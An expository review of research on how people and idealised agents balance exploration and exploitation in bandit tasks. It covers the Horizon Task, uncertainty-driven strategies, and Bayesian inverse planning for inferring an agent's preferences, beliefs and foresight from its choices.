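To tell exploratory choices from exploitative ones, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, made people's first few choices for them. In their Horizon Task, a person plays a series of short games with two slot machines. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* uses the same task and gives the details. Each machine pays points from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 8, and the averages can change between games. A game lasts 5 or 10 trials, and the experimenter dictates the first four, which leaves the person one or six free choices.

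The dictated trials control what the person knows before choosing freely. In some games the person sees one play of one machine and three of the other, and in the rest they see two plays of each. In the short games the person has only one free choice, so they can't use what they learn from it in a later one. Any exploration that has a purpose should therefore show up as a difference between the short games and the long ones.

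*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* describes measures of two kinds of exploration. Directed exploration is the increase, from short games to long ones, in how often people choose the machine they have seen only once. Random exploration is the same increase in how often they choose the machine with the lower average when they have seen each machine twice. Neither machine is more informative in that case, so a preference for information can't explain the choice.

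The difference between exploratory and exploitative choices is easiest to see in a curve that plots how often people choose a machine against how far its observed average is ahead of the other's. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* reports such curves for the first free choice. In long games, the curve for the less familiar machine shifts sideways, because people choose it even when its average is somewhat lower. Someone who is indifferent when it is 10 points behind gives it a bonus of 10 points. The curves are also flatter in long games, so choices depend less sharply on the averages. For example, a person with a softmax $\alpha$ of 0.2 per point picks a machine that is 12 points behind about 8% of the time, compared with about 23% for a person with an $\alpha$ of 0.1.

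Wilson and colleagues concluded that people explore both by seeking information and by varying their choices more, and that they can control both. If so, an observer who treats all variability as error will mistake some exploration for error, because part of the variability increases when people can gain from it.

The games with two plays of each machine also let the observer label a choice as exploratory or exploitative without knowing the person's prior, provided the person expects the same from both machines at the start. Because both machines have been played equally often, the one with the higher observed average also has the higher posterior mean, however strong the prior is.

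In the games where one machine has been played once and the other three times, the machine with the higher average may not be the one the person expects to pay more. Suppose a person expects 50 points from any machine and gives that expectation the weight of one play. The first machine paid 60 on its only play, and the second averaged 58 over three. The person now expects 55 points from the first and 56 from the second. An observer who compares the raw averages would call a choice of the second machine exploratory, but it is exploitative because the person expects that machine to pay more.

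Results from the Horizon Task also cast some doubt on the finding of no bonus in the 2006 experiment. In the study of right frontopolar cortex, disrupting the region with magnetic stimulation affected directed exploration but not random exploration. The same region was more active during exploratory choices in the experiment by Daw and colleagues, whose best model explained those choices by noise alone. Some of those choices may have been aimed at information, but this evidence is suggestive at best because the stimulation results come from a different task.

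### Relative and total uncertainty

In work from 2018, Samuel Gershman separated directed from random exploration without changing the horizon, by using the difference in how a UCB agent and a Thompson sampler respond to uncertainty.

Take two arms with Gaussian beliefs, and write $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for the agent's uncertainty about each. A UCB agent with a fixed amount of noise $\lambda$ chooses arm 1 with probability

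$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(m_1 - m_2) + \beta(\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A Thompson sampler chooses it with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right).$$

Relative uncertainty, $\sigma_1 - \sigma_2$, makes the UCB agent more likely to choose the more uncertain arm. Total uncertainty, $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$, makes the Thompson sampler's choices less consistent. Suppose arm 1's estimated reward is 2 points higher than arm 2's. If both uncertainties rise from 1 to 3, the Thompson sampler's chance of choosing arm 1 falls from 92% to 68%. The UCB agent's chance doesn't change, because relative uncertainty is still zero.

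*Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* recounts Gershman's earlier finding that a hybrid of UCB and Thompson sampling matched human choices in a two-armed task, with relative uncertainty driving directed exploration and total uncertainty driving random exploration. The later study scanned 31 people as they chose between arms labelled safe or risky, which let the experimenters set the uncertainty directly. Two risky arms have high total uncertainty but no relative uncertainty, while pairing a risky arm with a safe one gives the person a reason to prefer the risky arm for its information.

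Fan, Gershman and Phelps, in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, found the same two patterns across two studies with 985 people in total. They added a third strategy, undirected exploration, which depends only on the difference in value between the arms and is the ordinary softmax noise of the 2006 model. "Random exploration" in their paper therefore covers only the noise that grows with uncertainty, whereas in the Horizon Task it covers any noise that grows with the number of choices left.

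### Bonus or preference?

An observer trying to learn an agent's preferences may be unable to tell whether it chose an uncertain arm for the information or because it likes what the arm gives, since both explanations can fit the same choices.

In the worked example, the standard deviation of the agent's beliefs is 0.29 for B and 0.18 for A. A bonus weight of 1.5 offsets B's lower expected payoff and makes the agent indifferent between the arms. An agent with no interest in information would also be indifferent if it got an extra 0.17 of enjoyment from B, whether or not B paid out. As long as the uncertainties stay the same, the bonus is constant, so an observer can always interpret it as utility.

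The uncertainties change as the agent learns. If B gives a reward on five of its first ten pulls, the standard deviation falls to 0.14 and the bonus halves, but the agent's enjoyment of B stays the same. This difference would distinguish a bonus from a fixed preference for B, but not from a preference for novelty, which also wears off. The study of exploration across development therefore measures novelty separately from uncertainty. It bases novelty on how often a participant has seen an option during the whole task, and uncertainty on the wins and losses in the current block.

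A person may also like or dislike uncertainty for its own sake. To account for this, the Horizon Task counts only the change from each person's baseline as exploration. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that the baseline comes from the games with one free choice and includes the person's attitude to ambiguity and their general variability. The baseline would also include a pessimistic prior about unfamiliar machines. Subtracting it assumes that the effects of these attitudes and of the value of information add together, and that the attitudes don't change with the horizon.

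Besides the horizon, experimenters have varied whether a person has to choose an option to learn about it (Nussenbaum, 2024). If the information arrives either way, a person has no reason to choose a worse option to get it, but someone who simply likes the uncertain option should keep choosing it.

Other experiments separate payoff from information within a single choice. In *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation in an Information-Selective Symmetric Reversal Bandit Task*, Horvath, Colcombe and colleagues (2021) had 24 people choose between a square and a triangle 160 times each. One shape won a point 85% of the time and otherwise lost one, and the other shape did the reverse. The shapes swapped roles every 17 to 23 trials without warning. People saw the result only if they chose the shape on a particular side of the screen, and they knew which side.

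When the better shape was on the informative side, people chose it 87% of the time. When it was on the other side, they chose it 66% of the time, and in the other 34% they chose the worse shape and saw its reward. Some of that 34% probably wasn't exploration, because some people had lost track of which shape was better and thought they were exploiting. The drop of 21 percentage points is a better guide to how much the information mattered. Each shape was the better one on half the trials, so a preference for squares can't explain the drop, though plain curiosity about the result could.

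*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* removes the payoff from the exploratory phase. Participants sampled blue and orange cards from pairs of decks on four tables, and learned only at the test which colour would earn a reward. Because neither colour had any value during exploration, a preference for an outcome could not explain their choices. Uncertainty predicted those choices better than the expected information from the next card or the number of earlier visits to a table did.

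In all these designs, the experimenter controls the payoffs, the information or the time left. Someone who watches an agent in ordinary life has to rely on similar variation occurring naturally. If a diner tries new restaurants in her first month in a town but none in her last week, she was probably exploring on those early visits. If she still goes somewhere new on her last evening, she more likely expected to enjoy the dinner.

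### Can the fitted parameters be trusted?

In a parameter recovery test, researchers simulate agents with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated choices, and check whether they get the same parameters back. A model recovery test checks whether the fitting procedure identifies the rule that produced the data. Horvath and colleagues ran both tests on their set of models before applying it to people. The card study confirmed that its analysis could identify the true strategy in simulated data.

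Passing these tests shows that the data could distinguish the candidates if one of them were true, but not that any of them is true of people. The tests are also easier to pass with some tasks than with others, for the same reason that the bonus was hard to estimate in free play. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* reports that the fitted weights on expected value and on the exploration bonus were negatively associated in a three-armed task, though the overall effect within participants was small. People who care more about payoff may care less about information, but fitting alone can also produce a pattern like this when an error in one weight makes up for an error in the other.

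Another way to check a measure of exploration is to see whether it gives consistent results across tasks. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality and psychiatric assessments* uses three common tasks: a two-armed bandit, a drifting bandit like the one Daw and colleagues used, and the Horizon Task. The model-based estimates were consistent across tasks but were not linked to what people reported about themselves in questionnaires. This is hard to square with Fan and colleagues' finding of less directed exploration in people prone to physical symptoms of anxiety. A person's exploration bonus may be a stable feature of how they play bandit tasks, but it would be risky to assume it reflects much more than that.

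Another problem is that the noise term absorbs whatever the model leaves out. If a person always avoids the machine that has just paid badly, the habit will be counted as noise in a model that has no term for it. An experimenter can check for hidden habits by giving the person the same game twice, since a habit would lead to the same choice both times, while random noise would come out differently.

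Some people may not form the estimates that the labels depend on. For a University of Edinburgh student project, *Investigating the Models People Use to Guide Decision-Making Behaviour*, Laverty (2020) looked for bandit games in which an extended win-stay-lose-shift rule would do badly and be easy to tell from other rules. Under this rule, a player has one probability of staying with an option after a win and another of shifting after a loss. Among 138 participants, fewer followed the rule than in ordinary games, but it was still the most common. A student project carries limited weight, and Laverty notes that published studies disagree about how well the rule fits people. But if someone does play this way, a fitted model would still label their choices exploratory or exploitative, based on estimates they never formed.

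## How are utility, belief and foresight inferred together?

The experimenters in these studies set the payoffs themselves, so they had a fair idea of what each one was worth to the people choosing. Someone watching a diner doesn't know how much she values each meal, and has to infer her tastes, her beliefs and how far ahead she plans from the same few choices.

### Running a planner backwards

The usual method is to model how an agent would plan given its preferences and beliefs, and then use Bayes' rule to infer them from its choices.

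1. Write a program that chooses as the agent would. It takes a set of utilities, a prior belief, a planning horizon and a noise level, and returns a probability for each action.
2. Run the program for every candidate agent at every point in the record, and multiply together the probabilities of the actions the real agent took.
3. Multiply each result by how plausible the observer thought that candidate was beforehand, and rescale so that the results sum to one.

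*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, the textbook in StampyAI's collection, describes a candidate agent by six quantities:

$$\theta = \langle U, \alpha, b_0, k, \nu, C \rangle.$$

$U$ is the agent's utilities, $\alpha$ its softmax reliability and $b_0$ its prior belief. The constant $k$ sets how strongly it prefers rewards to come soon, $\nu$ records whether it foresees its own changes of mind, and $C$ is the number of steps it looks ahead. Given a record of states $s$, observations $o$ and actions $a$, the posterior is

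$$P(\theta \mid (s,o,a)_{0:n}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=0}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, b_i, U, \alpha, k, \nu, C).$$

The belief $b_i$ adds no new unknown at each step, because the candidate's prior and the agent's observations so far determine it. The observer ends up with a probability for each complete candidate agent. To learn about one quantity, such as how much the agent likes noodles, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the candidates that share a given value of it.

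### Agents that change their minds

Evans and colleagues applied the method to agents that may have false beliefs and may also abandon their own plans. Their agent follows the softmax rule, with an expected utility that looks ahead:

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big].$$

Here $d$ is the delay from the present, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the agent expects to take there. An agent that is unsure of the state averages over its current belief, which it updates after each observation.

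Multiplying a reward's value by $1/(1+kd)$ is called hyperbolic discounting. The fraction falls steeply at first and then flattens out as the delay $d$ grows. With $k = 1$ per day, \$100 today is worth 100 to the agent and \$110 tomorrow is worth 55, so it takes the \$100. The same two payments after 30 and 31 days are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so it plans to wait for the larger one. But on the thirtieth day it changes its mind and takes the \$100, because the choice is then between \$100 that day and \$110 the next.

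A naive planner doesn't foresee this because it assumes that its future self will weigh the options as it does now. A sophisticated planner predicts its future choices correctly. In the program, the two differ only in the delay they use when simulating their next action, which is $d+1$ for the naive planner and 0 for the sophisticated one.

Suppose a doughnut shop is four steps ahead of an agent with $k = 1$, and a vegetarian café is three steps beyond it. A doughnut gives 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, while the café gives −10 and then 20. Ignoring the cost of walking, the doughnut is worth 0.33 and the café 0.97 at the start, so the agent sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 5 and the café 1.5. A naive agent goes in, whereas a sophisticated agent would have taken a longer road that avoids the shop, if there was one.

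Evans and colleagues use a map with a second branch of the doughnut chain nearer the start. An agent that simply wanted a doughnut would have gone there. If an agent instead heads towards the café and then stops at the farther branch, the remaining explanations are that its choices are very noisy or that it is naive. A naive agent must value the café more than the doughnut, since it set out for the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnut on the way.

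### The closed noodle shop

The longer road to the café goes past the closed noodle shop. An agent that takes it may have been heading for noodles, avoiding the doughnuts or choosing badly.

How much we can infer about the agent's utility for noodles from its route depends on whether it thought the shop was open. Evans and colleagues find that if the agent was confident the shop was open, the route is most plausible when the agent's utility for noodles is high. If the agent thought the shop was closed, the route is equally plausible whatever that utility is.

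A smaller version illustrates the trade-off. An agent can go straight to a café worth 5 or take a longer route past a noodle shop. If it doesn't eat at the noodle shop, it continues to the café and ends up with 4. The observer considers four candidates, gives them equal weight and sets $\alpha = 2$. The agent then takes the longer route.

| Noodles are worth | Agent's chance that the shop is open | Probability of going round | Posterior |
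|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 0.996 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 5% | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.12 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.12 | 0.085 |

The observer is now 83% sure that the agent likes noodles. If the observer learns that the agent had seen a notice saying the shop was probably closed, and so gave it only a 5% chance of being open, the 83% drops to 58%. If the observer learns instead that the agent was confident the shop was open, the 83% rises to 89%. News about the agent's belief changes the estimate of its utility, and vice versa, so an observer who estimated the utility first and the belief afterwards would miss these changes.

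### Comparing the model with human judges

In an example from Evans and colleagues, an agent choosing where to eat goes to a doughnut chain twice and takes the long road to a vegetarian café once. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, even though it chose doughnuts more often, because the long road looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café trip as noise.

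The probability of 0.59 depends partly on the observer's assumptions about noise. It would be higher if the observer had initially thought very noisy agents less likely.

There is no independent record of what these imaginary agents want, so people judged the same behaviour. In the first experiment, 120 people saw the agent either stop for a doughnut or take the long road to the café. They knew that its beliefs were accurate and had seen it choose the café twice before. They rated explanations from 1 to 3, with giving in to temptation rated highest for the doughnut stop and avoiding temptation rated highest for the long road. Wanting variety and simply preferring doughnuts or a long walk scored lower.

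The second experiment removed the earlier episodes and the assurance about beliefs. People wrote their own explanations, 31 for the doughnut stop and 40 for the long road with the noodle shop closed, and the researchers sorted them into temptation, false belief, preference and other. The model's three most likely explanations matched people's in each case, with false beliefs and preferences ahead of temptation. Temptation ranks lower in the model because it explains these paths only if the utilities fall in a narrow range. The agent walks past the doughnuts if the café's utility is slightly too high, and never sets out for the café if it is slightly too low.

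In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three occasions described above, and 54% concluded that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%, but the match is weaker than it looks, because 54% is the share of people who chose the café and 59% is the probability the model gave it. If everyone had believed the café 59% likely and named the likelier option, all 50 would have chosen it. The paper also gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points, but that is about one standard error for a sample of 50. The correct interval would be about 14 points either way, and both ranges include an even split. The result does show that people didn't just count choices, since most of them would then have said doughnuts.

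Agreement with human judges is also a limited test of accuracy, because people and the model could make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority for later work.

People seem to be practised at this sort of inference. According to *Learning Structured Preferences*, children have learned by 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own, and can work out those preferences after seeing several choices. In one experiment on the adult version, which psychologists call inverse decision-making, participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. A model that inverted a decision rule made predictions in line with their rankings.

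Such a model uses the options a person rejected as well as the one they chose. If a friend sees a comedy at a cinema showing only comedies, you learn little about her taste, because she would have seen one whatever she preferred. You learn more if she chose it over four dramas. But the choosers in these experiments know their options, so the experiments don't show how well people infer preferences from the choices of someone who is still exploring.

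### Two kinds of short sight

Planning optimally in a bandit is hard, and the textbook defines two shortcuts that an agent might take.

A reward-myopic agent plans as if the game ended after $C_g$ more rounds. It replans after each round with the same horizon. When $C_g = 1$, the agent is greedy.

An update-myopic agent counts rewards through the final round but assumes that it will stop learning after $C_m$ more rounds. With $C_m = 1$, it evaluates an arm by how well it would do if it pulled that arm once, learned from the result and then kept to whichever arm looked best. It actually keeps learning, so it mispredicts its future behavior, much as the naive planner does.

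These agents choose differently in three simple problems. In the first, Lena has ten dinners to come and there is a 40% chance that the restaurant next door is good. In the second, Omar has thirty dinners to come and the chance that the restaurant is good is 5%. The third problem has a hundred rounds and two arms. The known arm always pays 0.75, and the untested arm pays 1 or 0, with every success rate equally likely.

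| | Greedy ($C_g = 1$) | Reward-myopic ($C_g = 5$) | Update-myopic ($C_m = 1$) | Fully forward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena, ten dinners | Stays | Tries it | Tries it | Tries it |
| Omar, thirty dinners | Stays | Stays | Tries it | Tries it |
| Slow-to-learn arm, 100 rounds | Stays | Stays | Stays | Tries it |

Omar's trial is worthwhile only if he has at least twenty-six dinners to come, so thirty are enough but five are not. The update-myopic agent recognizes this because it learns everything from a single visit.

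The update-myopic agent fails on the last problem because one pull can't change which arm it prefers. A success would raise its estimate of the untested arm only from 0.5 to 0.67, still below 0.75. Three successes in a row would raise it to 0.8, and a fully forward-looking agent can plan for that. If it drops the arm at the first failure and keeps it after three successes, it gains about 0.9 in expectation over the hundred rounds.

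Ignoring future learning can do more harm outside bandit problems. In one of the textbook's examples, someone in a foreign city knows a restaurant worth 3. Two others are farther away, one worth 5 and the other 0, and the person could tell which is which by looking inside. If the walk is longer than $C_m$, an update-myopic agent expects that it still won't be able to tell them apart when it arrives. It therefore values each at 2.5 and either chooses the known restaurant or looks into another one nearby. An observer who assumed perfect planning might conclude that the agent doesn't care much about eating at the best restaurant.

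Both shortcuts can work well in bandits, which makes them hard to detect. The textbook reports that an update-myopic agent scored about as well as an optimal one in two-armed games of five rounds. Over a hundred rounds, a greedy agent with plenty of softmax noise did nearly as well as an agent that knew the arms, because its random pulls gave it information it hadn't planned to collect. An observer who sees an agent try an untested arm therefore has to consider both foresight and noise as explanations.

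Impatience can also look like a lack of foresight. The textbook describes a skier with ten winters left who knows that Tahoe is worth 1 and gives Chile a 10% chance of being worth 5 and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. Trying Chile the first winter means an expected loss of 0.5 that winter. If she values all winters equally, the expected gain over the other nine is 3.6. If each winter is worth half as much to her as the one before, the expected gain is only 0.4, so she never goes, even though she plans perfectly well.

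People's choices in bandit problems seem to fall between greedy choice and full planning. *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* compares human choices with several models. The best fit was a learner that gives less weight to older results and plans by the Knowledge Gradient rule, which is the update-myopic rule with $C_m = 1$. This model predicted individual choices better than optimal Bayesian learning, epsilon-greedy or win-stay-lose-shift. But Laverty found that win-stay-lose-shift was the most common rule, so an observer would be unwise to assume that everyone plans the same way.

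A different approach treats apparent planning errors as consequences of mistaken beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) assumes that the agent acts optimally according to its own internal model of the task, and tries to infer that model. On this view, Lena could be planning perfectly but wrongly believe that each dinner is her last. Her recorded choices would be the same if she knew more dinners remained but considered only tonight's. The difference would matter to someone advising her, because telling her how many dinners remain might correct a false belief but might not change a habit of looking only at tonight.

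### Inferring a taste for chocolate

The textbook applies joint inference to a bandit with two arms. One always gives chocolate. The other always gives champagne or always gives nothing, and the agent puts the chance of champagne at 30%. The observer knows this, and knows that the agent values champagne at 20 and getting nothing at 0. The observer starts out thinking that chocolate is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 19, or 25, so its estimate of chocolate's value is initially 10.2. The agent pulls the chocolate arm first.

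Let chocolate be worth $c$, with $c$ below 20. Over $T$ rounds, staying with chocolate gives $cT$. Trying the other arm first gives $6T + 0.7c(T-1)$, because the agent goes back to chocolate if it finds nothing. An optimal agent therefore stays only if

$$c > \frac{6T}{0.3T + 0.7}.$$

A greedy agent stays whenever chocolate is worth more than 6, however long the game.

The textbook compares an observer who assumes optimal planning with one who also allows for reward-myopic agents. The second observer gives a 40% prior probability to $C_g = 1$ and divides the rest among values from 2 to 10. Calculating with these numbers and almost no choice noise gives the following estimates.

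| Rounds to play | An optimal agent stays if chocolate is worth more than | Estimated value of chocolate, assuming optimal planning | Estimated value, allowing for myopia | Estimated $C_g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 15.9 | 19.0 | 15.0 | 2.3 |

In a longer game, an optimal agent has more to gain from trying the other arm, so the first observer has to conclude that an agent who refuses likes chocolate a great deal. The second observer can attribute some of the refusal to short-sightedness. As the game gets longer, this observer's estimate of how much the agent likes chocolate hardly changes, while the estimate of $C_g$ falls. If the observer didn't know the agent's beliefs about the other arm, a low prior on champagne could also explain the refusal.

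### The cost of the calculation

In a bandit with rewards of 1 or 0, an agent's knowledge can be summarized by its count of successes and failures on each arm. Over a hundred rounds, there are about 4.6 million possible sets of counts with two arms and about 350 billion with four. A planning program that looks ahead to the last round has to value every set it might reach, and the observer has to run the program again for each candidate agent. Ten possible values for each of the six quantities in $\theta$ would make a million candidates.

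Evans and colleagues kept this computation manageable by using small maps, putting the continuous quantities on a coarse grid, and storing and reusing intermediate results. Other methods search for the most likely agent by following the gradient of the likelihood. This avoids checking every point on a grid, but it can find only one good explanation when several fit.

Modelling a short-sighted agent takes less computation because the program doesn't have to look as far ahead. It may also be more accurate. According to the textbook, people make systematic errors even in small planning problems that computers solve easily, so a model that does the full calculation may not match how real people plan.

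### How much depends on the observer's prior

The posterior can only include types of agent that the observer thought of in advance. The textbook shows what happens when the observer leaves out the correct type, using the example of a person who has ten days to finish a task and waits until the last day.

A naive hyperbolic discounter can behave like this while caring about the task. Suppose the work has a utility of -1, the reward comes a day later and has a utility of 4, each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1, and $k = 2$. Today, the agent values working now at 0.33 and working tomorrow at 0.45, so it waits. The next day it makes the same comparison and waits again. On the last day, the work is still just worth doing.

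An observer who considers only time-consistent agents misjudges an agent that puts off a task until the last minute. With two days left, this observer is almost certain that the agent doesn't care about the task and gives it a 0.5% chance of doing the work at the last minute. An observer who allows for naive discounting gives it about 20%. When the agent does the work, the first observer has to conclude that the agent cared all along and that its choices are almost random. The second observer raises the estimated reward and barely changes the estimate of noise in the agent's choices.

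Even when an observer considers the right kind of agent, the inferred preferences can still depend on the prior probability given to it. Suppose the observer of a nine-round chocolate game considers only two kinds of planner, greedy and fully forward-looking. The observer estimates the value of chocolate at 17.7 if the prior probability of a greedy agent is 10%, and at 13.8 if it is 90%.

Watching the rest of the game wouldn't make these observers agree, because both kinds of planner, having chosen chocolate once, would choose it eight more times. The agent learns nothing from a chocolate it already expected, and with fewer rounds left it has even less reason to try the other arm.

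## What does it show when an agent never tries an option, or drops it early?

The agent in the chocolate game never finds out whether the other arm holds champagne, but an observer may be more interested in that arm than in the chocolate. For example, a friend deciding whether to take Lena to the restaurant next door wants to know whether she would like it, and his only evidence is that she has never been there.

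### When an untested arm is worth a trial

An agent chooses each round between a known arm, which always pays $s$, and an untested arm. It assigns probability $p$ to the untested arm always paying $u$, and probability $1-p$ to it always paying 0. The agent prefers $u$ to $s$, and it could learn which amount the untested arm pays by pulling it once.

The chocolate calculation carries over to this general case. With $T$ rounds left, staying with the known arm earns $sT$, and trying the other arm first earns, in expectation,

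$$p\,uT + (1-p)\,s(T-1),$$

so the trial gains $pT(u-s) - (1-p)s$. A forward-looking agent makes it if this is positive, which means

$$p > \frac{s}{T(u-s)+s}.$$

A greedy agent compares only the next round's payoffs, $pu$ and $s$, so it tries the arm if $p > s/u$.

With $s = 1$ and $u = 2$, the thresholds are $1/(T+1)$ and $1/2$. They are equal when one round is left. With ten rounds left, a forward-looking agent needs to give the arm only a 9% chance of being good, and with a hundred rounds left, about 1%. The greedy agent needs 50% regardless of how many rounds are left.

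The same formula fits the diners if we replace $s$ in the forward-looking threshold with $6 - 2 = 4$, because a bad dinner is worth 2 instead of 0. With ten dinners to come, a forward-looking diner needs a chance of $4/34$, or 12%, and a greedy one needs 57%. Omar's 5% is below both thresholds, and Lena's 40% is between them.

If a forward-looking agent is going to try the arm, it does so in the first round. Each round of delay lowers its expected reward by $p(u-s)$ and, as in the chocolate game, it learns nothing by waiting. The observer therefore learns everything from the first choice, unless something unexpected happens later, such as the usual restaurant getting worse.

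This holds only for an agent that makes no random choices. If the agent's choices are noisy, every further round without a trial is new evidence. Suppose an agent considers only the current round but follows the softmax rule with $\alpha = 2$, and gives the untested arm a 30% chance of being good. It pulls that arm with probability 0.31 in each round if the good outcome is worth $u = 2$ to it, and with probability 0.15 if $u = 0.5$. The probability of ten rounds without a pull is about 2% if $u = 2$ and 19% if $u = 0.5$. After seeing those ten rounds, an observer who began with even odds on the two values would put the chance that the agent would like the arm ($u = 2$) at only 12%.

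### Eight possible agents

This example again has no noise, but the observer is now unsure about the agent. The known arm pays 1 and there are ten rounds. The untested arm's good outcome is worth 2 to an agent that would like the arm and 0.5 to one that would not. The agent gives that outcome a probability of either 0.3 or 0.05, and is either greedy or forward-looking. These combinations give eight possible agents, which the observer considers equally likely.

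| Good outcome is worth | Agent's probability of it | Greedy | Forward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | Stays | Tries it |
| 2 | 0.05 | Stays | Stays |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | Stays | Stays |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | Stays | Stays |

Only one of the eight candidates tries the arm. If the observer sees no trial, seven remain, and three of them would like the arm. Ten rounds of apparent rejection therefore lower the probability of liking only slightly, from 1/2 to 3/7. The probability that the agent is greedy and the probability that it has a low prior each rise from 1/2 to 4/7.

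A general formula shows where the weakness comes from. Let $\ell$ be the observer's initial probability that the agent would like the arm, and let $q$ be the chance that an agent who would like it tries it. An agent who would not like it never tries it, so

$$P(\text{would like it} \mid \text{no trial}) = \frac{\ell(1-q)}{1-\ell q}.$$

Here $\ell = 1/2$ and $q = 1/4$, which gives 3/7, or about 43%. If the observer knew that the agent samples nearly everything she might enjoy, so that $q$ was 0.9, the same ten rounds would lower the probability to 9%. An observer's conclusion from an untried option therefore depends mostly on how readily the agent tries things.

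### Explaining away

The observer's estimate moves again on learning something else about the agent.

| After seeing no trial, the observer also learns that the agent | Probability that it would like the arm |
|---|---|
| (nothing more) | 3/7 |
| is greedy | 1/2 |
| has a low prior | 1/2 |
| is forward-looking | 1/3 |
| has the higher prior | 1/3 |
| is forward-looking and has the higher prior | 0 |

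A greedy agent stays with the known arm whether or not it would like the other one, so the observer learns nothing about that preference from its staying. A forward-looking agent that gives the other arm a 30% chance would have tried it if it might like it, so the observer can rule out that the agent would like that arm.

Statisticians call this pattern explaining away. When an event has several possible causes, evidence for one weakens the case for the others. Before the observer sees any choices, the agent's tastes and foresight are independent. Afterwards they are linked, because the observer needs at least one reason why the agent stayed. Learning about any one cause then changes the probabilities of the others. If the agent mentions that it would love a good dinner next door, the probability that it is greedy and the probability that it has a low prior each rise from 4/7 to 2/3. If it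 says that it would hate even the best dinner there, both drop back to 1/2, because dislike alone explains why it stayed.

### An arm dropped after a few pulls

Dropping an arm after trying it should be better evidence of dislike than never trying it, because the agent has some experience of the arm. How much better depends on how easily the agent gives up.

Suppose a greedy agent has a known arm worth 0.5 and another arm that pays 1 or 0. It starts with a uniform prior on the other arm's success rate, so it expects 0.5 from that arm too, and it breaks ties in favour of the arm it is less sure of. After $k$ successes in $n$ pulls, it expects $(k+1)/(n+2)$ from that arm. This falls below 0.5 as soon as failures outnumber successes. The agent then switches to the known arm and never comes back, because it gets no more information about the arm it left.

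Let the arm's true success rate be 0.7, comfortably better than the known arm, and let $r$ be the probability that failures ever get one ahead. That happens at once with probability 0.3. Otherwise the first pull is a success, and failures then have to make up two steps, one after the other, which has probability $r^2$. So

$$r = 0.3 + 0.7r^2,$$

and the solutions are 1 and 3/7. The smaller one applies because successes tend to pull ahead. The agent abandons this good arm forever with probability 3/7, or 43%, and in seven out of ten of those cases it does so after a single pull.

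An observer who knows the agent's rule can reconstruct what happened from the pulls alone. A departure after $2k+1$ pulls means $k$ successes and $k+1$ failures. If the observer also began with a uniform prior, its estimate of the success rate is

$$\frac{k+1}{2k+3}.$$

| The agent leaves after | Observer's estimate of the success rate | Chance that the arm is better than the known one | How often this happens with a 0.7 arm |
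|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pull | 0.33 | 25% | 30% |
| 3 pulls | 0.40 | 31% | 6.3% |
| 5 pulls | 0.43 | 34% | 2.6% |

The observer's estimate of a dropped arm's value is the same as what the agent believed when it dropped the arm. The observer never saw a reward, but it has the same evidence as the agent, so it can't make a better estimate. It should also be as unsure as the agent was. An arm dropped after one pull still has a one-in-four chance of being better than the arm the agent went back to.

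If the agent leaves an arm later, that suggests the arm is better, but the estimate stays below 0.5 whenever the agent leaves. If the agent never leaves, the estimate is about 0.81.

The same early departure would be harder to explain if the agent were forward-looking. After one failure the agent expects only 1/3 from the arm, so another pull lowers its expected reward for that round by 1/6. But two successes in a row, which it gives a probability of 1/6, would raise its estimate to 0.6 and add an expected 0.1 to its reward in every remaining round. With thirteen or more rounds to go, the expected gain from another pull outweighs that loss. If an agent with hundreds of rounds left gives up after one failure, it isn't a forward-looking agent with a uniform prior, and the observer has to look for short-sightedness, a lower prior or a mistake.

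### The hot stove effect

The greedy agent above shows the "hot stove effect". An agent that underrates an arm stays away from it, so nothing corrects the mistake, whereas an agent that overrates an arm keeps pulling it and discovers the error. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* traces the name to Mark Twain's story of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one.

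In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) used the effect to show that learning alone can make people and organisations look averse to risk and change, which observers usually attribute to a trait. Repeating whatever has worked creates a bias against risky and novel options that look worse at first than they are.

The greedy agent stays with an arm that always pays 0.7 after the first pull, but it abandons an arm that pays 1 with probability 0.7 43% of the time. The two arms have the same mean, and the agent cares only about the mean. An observer who watched many such agents after they had settled would see them favour the safe arm, and might well conclude that they dislike risk.

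Simulations of a standard learning model lead to a similar conclusion. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, simulated agents choose between a safe and a risky option by the softmax rule. They become too averse to the risky option when they weight recent payoffs heavily or when their choices follow their estimates closely. Denrell and March likewise found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning leaves agents more willing to take risks and try new things. But such agents also stay longer with options that really are poor.

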